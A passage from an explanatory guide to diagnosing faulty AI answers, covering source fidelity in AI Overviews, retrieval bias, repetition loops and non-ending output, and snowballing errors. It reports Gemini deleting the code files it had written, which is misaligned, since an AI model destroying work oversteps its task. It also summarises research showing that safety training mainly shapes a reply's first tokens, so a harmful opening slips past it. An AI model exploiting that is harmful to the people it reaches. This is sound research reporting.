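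Some propagandists deliberately publish large numbers of pages, and others disguise where a story came from. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that a Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in a year to influence chatbots rather than human readers. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, so an investigator has to check the supposed publisher's own site.

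Machine-written pages may make copying harder to spot, because a model can express the same claim in new words each time. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16% of the pages the four products cited as written by AI. Such programs make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate, but it is sensible to trace its claims to an earlier source.

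Finally, the investigator should search by hand for a good page that answers the question. If none exists, there was a data void, and the product should probably have said that it had no reliable answer. If the product's search returns a good page for the neutral question but not for the loaded one, the loaded wording kept it out. If the search returns it for neither, the cause may be poor matching, a low ranking or a publisher's block. If the good page was already among the sources, the search worked and the fault lies in how the model used them.

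## Checking what the model did with its sources

An answer can be wrong even when the search returns a sound page. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) recounts a case noted by the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington. A Google AI Overview stated that, according to studies, women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study had actually found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion. Better search results would not have prevented the error, because the model reversed the finding of the study it cited.

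### Repeating, misreading and adding

The search about the weedy lawn might retrieve a gardening page with the sentence "Vinegar kills young weeds but also damages grass." If the model then writes that vinegar leaves grass unharmed, it has misread a sound source. If it writes that vinegar should be sprayed twice a week and the page contains no schedule, it has added a claim. If the advice on the page is to use petrol and the model repeats it, the model has accurately reproduced a bad source, as it did with rocks and glue.

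| What the sources contain | Are they right? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim | No | The model repeated a bad source |
| The opposite of the claim | Yes | The model misread a sound source |
| Nothing on the point | Either | The model added the claim |
| Both the claim and its opposite | Not all of them | The model took one side of a conflict |

A claim that isn't in the model's sources may still be true, because the model could have learned it in training. An answer can also contradict its source and be right, if the source is wrong. So the investigator has to check separately whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

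### How to run the check

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. "It opened in 1986 and closed in 2004" becomes two claims, with the name of the place instead of "it".
2. Compare every claim with the saved documents and copy out the passage that supports or contradicts it. Make sure that each number belongs to the right thing. If a page lists one mower at $300 and another at $400 and the answer swaps them, both numbers appear in the source but both claims are wrong.
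3. Check the supported claims against a reliable source that did not take its information from the cited pages.
4. Run the same question again several times with the documents removed, then several times with them replaced.

Rerunning the question without the documents helps show where a claim came from. Suppose the model recommends spraying twice a week in 18 of 20 runs with the documents, although none of them contains that schedule. If it still does so in 17 of 20 runs without them, it probably learned the schedule in training. If the schedule appears in only 1 of 20, something in the documents prompts it.

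Removing the documents also makes the input much shorter and may lead the product to decline the question, so investigators can try replacing them with documents of similar length on another subject. A more precise test is to change one fact in a page and leave the rest as it was. If the page advises waiting two weeks before mowing and the investigator changes this to six, a model that relies on the page should switch to six. If it still answers two, it is relying on its training or on another document.

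Only the operator can make these substitutions inside the product. Outsiders can do the first three steps using the visible links. They can also paste the pages into the same model through its API, although the system prompt and other software will differ from the product's.

Checking claims one by one cannot detect what an answer leaves out. For example, a source may support the claim "Vinegar kills young weeds" but also warn that vinegar kills grass. If the answer omits that warning, a reader who follows it could ruin their lawn. The investigator should also read each source for warnings and conditions that the answer omitted.

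### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues carried out the first two steps. Their 55,393 queries produced 7,583 Overviews, and they could check 7,491 of them. They saved the text of the cited pages and used the model Grok 4.1 Fast, at a temperature of 0, to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the pages.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A source states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
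| A source supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| No source mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS |
| A source contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| The sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another source gave 2023) |

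Claim fidelity, the share of claims that the cited sources support, was 89.0%. Among the unsupported claims, those that no source mentioned were about 2.6 times as common as those that a source contradicted.

The average Overview made about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of 13-claim Overviews would be fully supported. Across Overviews of all lengths, 41.9% were fully supported. Some of that difference arises because shorter Overviews contain fewer claims that could lack support, but the unsupported claims also seem to be concentrated in some Overviews. The sources supported fewer than half the claims in 205 Overviews, and none of the claims in 64.

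The 11.0% figure is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video counted as unsupported. They found 5,658 unsupported claims in Overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Pages that change constantly also inflated the share of unsupported claims. In the category Google calls Climate, only 48.2% of claims had support, mainly because people were asking about the weather. The Overviews gave current temperatures from Google's data feeds, but the cited pages showed new figures by the time the researchers' software read them.

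The checking program made mistakes too. Two people reviewed the claims from 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but the program had missed another 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows how many of the missed facts had support. The reviewers also rechecked 100 of the program's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98, including all 20 for each of the three kinds of unsupported claim. That is reassuring, but a program that got one label in ten wrong would still have about a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right.

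The choice of queries limits how far an investigator can apply the result to other subjects. The queries were trending searches from one location in the United States, and just over half concerned sport. Health had the highest fidelity of any category, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews. Trending health searches may also be quite different from what someone with a worrying symptom would ask.

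When the same query produced an Overview on two different dates, the two Overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of comparisons. An investigator who checks a week-old answer against today's links is therefore almost certainly using a different set of pages from the one the answer cited.

### Better sources, but compared with what?

Xu and colleagues found that Overviews citing more credible websites were not noticeably more faithful to them. A model can accurately repeat an unreliable source or misstate a reliable one. An operator who replaces weak sources with strong ones should therefore not expect the model to misrepresent its sources any less.

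The researchers measured quality with PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Overview sources averaged 0.732, and links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.611.

That seems to contradict two other studies. Grossman and colleagues found slightly more questionable sources in Overviews than in ordinary search. Aral and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million results in 2024 and 2025, also found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones.

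Most of the disagreement with Grossman and colleagues probably comes from which links each study counted. Xu and colleagues included every link on the first page, an average of about 32 per query, and half of them led to platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Grossman and colleagues compared Overviews with an average of about nine ordinary results. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the highest links on the page, the Overviews' advantage disappeared.

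| First-page links included | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overview averages vary slightly because each row includes only queries with scored links on both sides.

The studies also used different queries and credibility measures. Grossman and colleagues rated sources only for questions about American politicians, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries. The other two studies sorted websites into credibility classes from the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check instead of using a continuous score. The choice of measure seems to matter less than the choice of links. Xu and colleagues also applied Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to the full page, and the Overviews still scored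 higher. A measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no significant difference.

On average, an Overview's sources are slightly less credible than the first link in the search results, but more credible than the social media posts further down. The credibility scores are for whole websites rather than the pages the model read, and about 40% of the links in Overviews had no score.

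### What a link under an answer means

In November 2026 Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners about how it chooses links and checks answers. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the part about links. Google's systems first check that the ranked search results are relevant to the query, then give the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. It writes the answer from this material, then cites pages that support the information. Finally, the systems choose which links to display, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

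If the model receives only snippets of a page, it may never see a condition stated elsewhere on that page. An outsider who reads the whole page would conclude that the model misread it, when the software had cut the condition out. Layout also affects which links appear, so the model may have used a page that the user cannot see, and a claim that looks invented may have a source. Checking for either problem requires the operator's record of the model's input.

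Google has also described Overviews as "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that, on average, only 31.5% of the domains an Overview cited were among the first five results on the page, and 48.0% were among the first ten. The related searches may explain much of this, because they have their own top results.

Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references to AI search answers increased people's trust in those answers, even when the references were incorrect or made up. The increase was larger among people with less education.

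### Correct answers without full support

The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test how accurate Google's AI Overviews were. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains the method. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with answers. One model judged whether each Overview answered the question correctly. Another, which Oumi had built to detect unsupported claims, compared the whole Overview with the text it cited.

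Oumi fully assessed 1,609 Overviews from early 2026, and about 91% were correct. Only 630 (39% of the total) were both correct and fully supported. Another 842 (52%) gave the right answer but contained at least one claim that the cited text did not support, so 57% of the correct answers lacked full support.

"Untrustworthy" in the title therefore covers many answers that were right, and some that were right on the main point but wrong on another. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Another said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to that organisation's website. If the proof was on the linked page, the model misread it or never received the relevant part.

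Across all 1,609 Overviews, the cited text supported 67% of claims, far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi compared claims only with the fragments that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page they could collect. A claim supported only by text three paragraphs below the fragment would count as unsupported in Oumi's test but supported in theirs. Oumi's test also used deliberately hard questions.

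Neither approach is simply right. A reader willing to search the cited pages will find support for about as many claims as Xu and colleagues did. Oumi's fragments may be closer to what the model received, but Webb acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows exactly what that was.

Oumi also compared Overviews from late 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, with those from early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. On 158 questions that it could assess both times, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Among correct answers, the share that were not fully supported rose from about 42% to 60%. Search Engine Land reported this rise as 37% to 56%, but those are percentages of all 158 answers.

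A new model can improve accuracy and still make answers harder to verify. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have considered this change an improvement. The figures are somewhat dated, since Google announced in November 2026 that it was bringing Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search.

Google's spokesperson told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets. Errors in the answer key would affect every figure that counts correct answers, including the 91% and the 39%, but not the finding that the cited text supported 67% of claims, because Oumi reached it by comparing the Overviews with their sources. The weak point of that finding is Oumi's own detector. People checked its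 judgements on just 25 accurate Overviews and found it was wrong about 3% of the time in one direction and never in the other.

### Whether added documents make answers more biased

A model that uses its documents faithfully can give more prejudiced answers as a result. Researchers measure this effect by comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieved documents.

*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) tested how retrieval affects fairness, using several models, retrievers (the programs that find the documents) and document collections. The effect depended on the size of the model, and retrieval often made the answers of small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, less fair. An operator that adds a search step to a small, cheap model therefore cannot assume that the results of an earlier fairness test still hold.

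The researchers proposed two remedies for small models. FairFT retrains the retriever to prioritize documents that lead the model to fairer answers. FairFilter leaves the retriever unchanged and removes biased content from the results before they reach the model. Both made the answers fairer without making the models less useful.

However, a filter can only remove the bias it detects. *No Free Lunch* (2024) compared document collections that were uncensored, partly censored or fully censored for unfair content, and found that retrieval could lead to biased answers even with the fully censored collection. Checking only the documents might therefore miss the problem.

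*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) trained 120 versions of the retriever component that converts text into vectors, each with a different degree of gender or political bias, and combined them with six language models. The bias of the whole system rose roughly linearly with the component's bias, but some models were much more sensitive to it than others. A neutral retriever did not always produce neutral answers, because the language model had a bias of its own. Sometimes the retriever had to be biased in the opposite direction to cancel it out.

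For a particular product, the investigator can run paired prompts first with no documents, then with one fixed set of documents for both prompts in each pair. If the gap between men and women is 2 percentage points without documents and 9 with them, adding the documents widened it by 7 points.

### When the official information was right

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using information from the city's web pages. In *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city.

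The law was clear, so this was not a data void, but it is uncertain which fault occurred. The search may have failed to find the page with the rule, or the model may have misread it. The model may also have filled a gap with what it had learned about the rest of the country, since many American states allow landlords to refuse vouchers. The city could have tested this by placing the correct page in the model's input and asking again. If the answer became correct, the search was at fault, and if it stayed wrong, the model was ignoring or misreading the page.

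The source is clearer in the Air Canada case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out bereavement refunds for completed trips. Comparing the reply with that page would have revealed the contradiction.

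The error may not have come from a language model, although the case is often cited as an example of one that did. The conversation took place around the time ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal that heard the dispute how its chatbot worked. An older program with a badly written stock reply could have made the same mistake. Claim checking would expose the error either way, but rerunning the question without the page would help only if the program had used the page.

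In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

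## Checking why an answer did not end

Some answers repeat a phrase for pages, drift into nonsense or break off mid-sentence instead of ending properly. These failures have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another. For example, raising the length limit when an answer is stuck in a loop only produces more repetition.

### How an answer stops

An answer stops at the end token, a stop string or the length limit. Many programming interfaces return a code that shows which of these ended it, and the investigator should look at that code first. Some interfaces use the same code for the end token and a stop string.

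A badly chosen stop string can end an answer too early or fail to end it at all. If the operator chooses "###" and the model uses those characters to mark headings, the answer stops at the first heading. If the stop string is "User:" but the model writes "User :", the software finds no match, and the model may go on to write the user's next question.

The length limit counts tokens, so it can cut off a good answer. In reasoning models, the limit often covers the intermediate text too, which can leave little room for the answer.

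### When an answer is certain to end

Let eₜ be the probability that the software selects the end token at step t, given that the answer has not already ended. Ignoring stop strings and length limits, the probability that the answer is still running after n steps is

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If eₜ never falls below a fixed positive value c, this product is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The answer therefore ends with probability 1, and its average length is at most 1/c tokens.

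It is not enough for the end token's probability to be above zero at every step. Suppose it is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability of continuing is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, and most of this cancels out because 1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². After n steps the product is

(n + 2) ÷ (2 × (n + 1))

This equals 3/4 after one step and 5/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2 without ever reaching it. Half of all answers never end.

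| End token's probability at each step | Still running after 1,000 tokens | Still running after 10,000 tokens | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/1,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 50.05% | 50.005% | 50% |

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. Let eₙ be the probability of the end token at step n, given that the answer has not ended earlier. An answer ends with probability 1 if and only if the end token is certain at some step or the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … grows without limit. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

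Du and colleagues also proved that any Transformer (the design behind most current language models) with a fixed number of layers will end its answer with probability 1 if the software samples from all the tokens. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the end token's probability cannot fall below some positive value. But that value may be tiny. If the probability stayed at one in a million, answers would average a million tokens.

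### How sampling rules can remove the end token

The proof assumes that the software can select any token, but many products discard unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token.

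Suppose the answer about the weedy lawn is complete, and the model gives a new line a probability of 92% and the end token 5%. If the software sampled from all the tokens, one answer in 20 would end there. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the new line, so no answer would end there.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that an answer can go on forever. They constructed a model in which the end token is always the least probable, but its probability never falls below a fixed positive value. Every answer ends if the software samples from all the tokens, but none ends if it discards even the single least probable token at each step.

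The researchers also tested real models, since nobody would deliberately build the one above. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, further on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. This should happen far less often with modern chatbots, which have had much more training in when to stop.

One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Another is to change the model. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, which they presented in 2023, set a minimum for the end token's probability at step t:

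1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

Here ε is a small positive number chosen in advance. The minimum rises towards 1, so the end token must eventually become the most probable, and even greedy decoding will then select it. In an earlier version by Welleck and colleagues, the end token's probability rose at every step. That fits language badly, because a text that could have stopped after one sentence may need several more once it continues. Choi and colleagues let the probability rise and fall as long as it stays above the minimum.

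Their model's output is guaranteed to end eventually, but not soon. The model predicted best with ε = 0.00001, and at that setting the minimum probability of the end token is only about 1% after 1,000 tokens and does not pass one half until about token 69,315. In their tests with GPT-2, 23% of greedy continuations were unfinished at 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, and this difference is well within the variation between training runs. A larger ε of 0.0005 reduced the unfinished share to 7% but made the model's predictions slightly worse.

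Sampling from the two most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one was a much simpler change, and it worked better in the same tests. With it, even the ordinary model finished essentially every continuation within 1,000 tokens.

### Repetition loops

Many answers that fail to end are stuck in a loop. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, because the model has more examples of the pattern in its input.

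At temperature 0, a loop can become permanent. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) considers a model that reads only its latest w tokens. If the model writes an opening of b tokens and then repeats a cycle of c tokens until the answer is b + c + w tokens long, the repetition will continue for ever. By then the model's whole input consists of the cycle, and the same input always produces the same next token. For a model that reads 8,000 tokens, with an opening of 200 tokens and a cycle of 12, the loop is permanent once the answer reaches 8,212 tokens.

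In real products, the answer may still end, because some products stop when the input is full instead of dropping the oldest tokens, and Larsen found in reruns that output can vary even at temperature 0.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied loops at higher temperatures. The probability that a loop continues for another round is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a loop has 20 tokens and each has a 99.9% chance of following the one before it, the loop has a 98% chance of continuing for one more round and about a 13.5% chance of continuing for 100.

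Top-p sampling can raise those chances to 100%. With a threshold of 0.9, the software discards every alternative, including the end token, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9. If this happens at every position in the loop, the loop is locked and the model cannot leave it. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models. Under top-p sampling, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under full sampling.

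Even so, a loop that could end may reach the token limit first. Chen and Wang asked one small model, Qwen3-4B, for 360 structured outputs such as tables, lists and computer data. With the model's recommended settings, 59 outputs looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, and 53 did so with the same temperature and full sampling.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops that a search for identical lines could miss. The smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models looped in 7 of 8 runs when asked to list the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans", but the entry numbers kept rising, so no two lines were identical.

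A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains. This penalty can itself cause runaway answers. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty to another Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 answers to a programming request reached the length limit, with increasingly broken code. The penalty had made the model less likely to reuse commands that the program needed more than once. A long, garbled answer without repetition is therefore a reason to check this setting.

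### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models are especially prone to loops because they often go back over earlier steps. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. At temperature 0, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it was trained on looped in only 4%. The small model looped more often on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

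One proposed cause of answers that do not end is imperfect learning. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding will pick it every time.

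A higher temperature makes loops rarer but doesn't correct the learning error, and the small models' responses stayed longer than the larger model's. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. An investigator who sets the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results could therefore create a loop that users never saw. Investigators can't test the effect of temperature on some later models. Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that these two Google models ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a developer sets.

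*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. The worst open model looped on 62% of them. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, but neither looped on two established sets of difficult questions. Newer releases have since replaced both models.

In the reasoning loops that were examined closely, the model started repeating an idea in different words before it repeated any text exactly. The investigator should therefore read back from the first sentence that is repeated word for word to find where progress stopped.

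A model can reason at length without being stuck in a loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a persistent loop only if it both repeats itself and reaches the length limit. But extra length can be a bad sign even without repetition. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), one small model's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. The longer responses may have been to harder problems, so length itself may not have caused the errors, but a higher limit would probably have corrected few of them.

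### ChatGPT's nonsense and Gemini's self-criticism

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish. Gizmodo quoted a user who said responses started normally and then turned into nonsense. According to ForkLog's *Users Report Nonsensical Responses from ChatGPT*, some responses mixed English, Spanish, Latin and random letters, while others repeated a single phrase.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the responses to an update meant to improve the service. On some arrangements of graphics chips, the programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results, so the model selected the wrong tokens. OpenAI fixed the fault by the next day.

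This was mainly a server fault. Wrong arithmetic could also have kept the software from selecting the end token, which might explain some of the repetition, but in its explanation OpenAI does not mention answers that failed to end.

In the summer of 2025, Gemini got stuck in a loop. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* describes a Reddit user who left Gemini working on a program in the code editor Cursor. After several failed attempts to fix a bug, Gemini wrote insults about itself. According to PC Gamer (2025), it then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

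Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug", though the phrase stopped after 86 repetitions. The published accounts do not establish whether the end token, a length limit or Cursor's own software stopped it. Gemini also looped in another way, by making repeated failed attempts to fix the same bug. A limit on the length of each answer would not have prevented that.

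Google DeepMind said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that it had already released updates to address it.

A developer's bug report about a later model, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, describes a clearer failure to end. When the developer sent more than 100 prompts at once, the model kept reasoning on 3% to 5% of them until it used up the token limit, whether that was 16,000 or 32,000. The interface returned the unfinished reasoning as the answer. Sending the same prompts one at a time would help show whether the heavy load mattered.

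### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What the answer looks like | What a test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing end token | A complete answer, followed by text that nobody asked for | The end token is improbable where the answer should have ended, or the sampling rule discards it |
| Loop | The same phrase, list entry or idea keeps coming back | A higher length limit produces more repetition |
| Server fault | Blank or garbled text | Unrelated questions fail at the same time, and the same input works after the servers recover |
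| Length cut-off | Sensible text that breaks off, often mid-sentence | A higher length limit produces a complete answer |

Server faults can appear to users in different ways. In February 2025, ChatGPT gave many users blank replies for about an hour and a half. According to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025), a misconfigured experiment had overloaded its servers.

A missing end token can also cause a loop, as it did in the small model that Yang and colleagues studied. If the model completed its answer before it began repeating itself, a missing end token is the most likely cause. If the repetition began before there was any answer, the model probably got stuck on the task.

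An operator can check by recording the end token's probability at the point where the answer was complete. If it is 80% in the previous version of the product and 0.1% in the current one, the model or its input has changed. If it is 5% in both versions but the current one has a stricter sampling rule, the rule is probably the cause. Outsiders can rarely see these probabilities, but they can try unrelated questions and check the company's status page.

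### Why ending on time does not make an answer safe

"Treat the weeds with petrol." is a complete answer, so the end token may be very likely after the full stop. The self-terminating model would end that answer too.

A length limit can make an answer more dangerous. If it cuts the answer off just before "but do not use this near children", the reader gets the instructions without the warning.

A product can also do damage even when its answer is short. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a screenshot from June 2025 in which Gemini wrote that it could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

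## Checking whether an early mistake was carried forward

An answer can stop at the right point and still be wrong from its first sentence on. If the answer about the weedy lawn opens with "Treat the weeds with petrol", that sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. The model then predicts what usually follows such advice, which is more likely to be a quantity and a method than a retraction.

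Bad openings can account for most of a product's dangerous answers even when they are rare. If 5% of answers open badly, and 60% of those turn out dangerous compared with 1% of the rest, then 3.95% of all answers are dangerous (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01). About three-quarters of those dangerous answers began with a bad opening.

### Explanations that follow a wrong first word

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether a model will support its own earlier mistake with claims it can otherwise recognise as false. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No", before writing any of the reasoning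 needed. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the answers right and GPT-4 got 16.6%.

Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. When asked about such claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had often made mistakes that they would have avoided if they had not already given an answer. However, all the claims in this check were false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised the scores.

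Asking the models to reason before answering removed the errors on questions about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it had usually built on an earlier mistake again, this time in its reasoning. Raising the temperature made little difference.

An investigator can run the same check on a bad answer by asking the model about the false claim in a new conversation, along with some similar claims that are true. If the model can tell them apart, it had the fact, and something earlier in the original text probably caused the error. If it accepts the false claim in the new conversation too, the error can be explained without an early mistake.

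### Safety training and the first few tokens

A model with no safety training will also mostly keep refusing once its reply has begun as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to two open models, each in a version with safety training and a version without. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase and let it continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

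The researchers then compared the trained and untrained versions token by token on a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

P(i) is the probability that the trained model gives to token i, and Q(i) is the untrained model's. If only two tokens are possible, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10% while the untrained one gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence D is about 1.15. If the trained model gives them 52% and 48% and the untrained one gives them 50% each, D is only 0.0008. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mainly changed how answers began, so it did much less to stop an answer that had got past its opening without a refusal.

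Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training methods encourage this. People who write example answers rarely start with harmful content and then refuse. If a model learns to refuse at the very start, training almost never penalises what it would have written later.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a model learns less from the later tokens of a refusal. The standard method of training on examples raises each token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.2 gets a push of 0.8, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01. Once a refusal is under way, the model can predict much of the rest even before this training, so the later tokens get smaller pushes.

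Researchers tested this explanation by measuring next-token probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. That still leaves a push of 0.5, whereas the proof assumes probabilities close to 1, so the explanation probably accounts for only part of the pattern.

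Later work suggests that safety training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signals of harm inside a model become clearer as it gets further into a harmful answer. The model may therefore contain the information needed to stop even when it continues.

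Reasoning seems to help too. The three safest of the 32 models compared in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models, although how a response opened still had a large effect on safety. As recently as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* described the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method has the model write a short assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. Most of the token-by-token evidence comes from fairly small open models.

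Harm can also begin late in an output. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. The first sentence of the output is a good place to start looking, but the investigator still has to check the rest.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that generating text one token at a time makes long answers inherently unreliable. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the formula from his slides:

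P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

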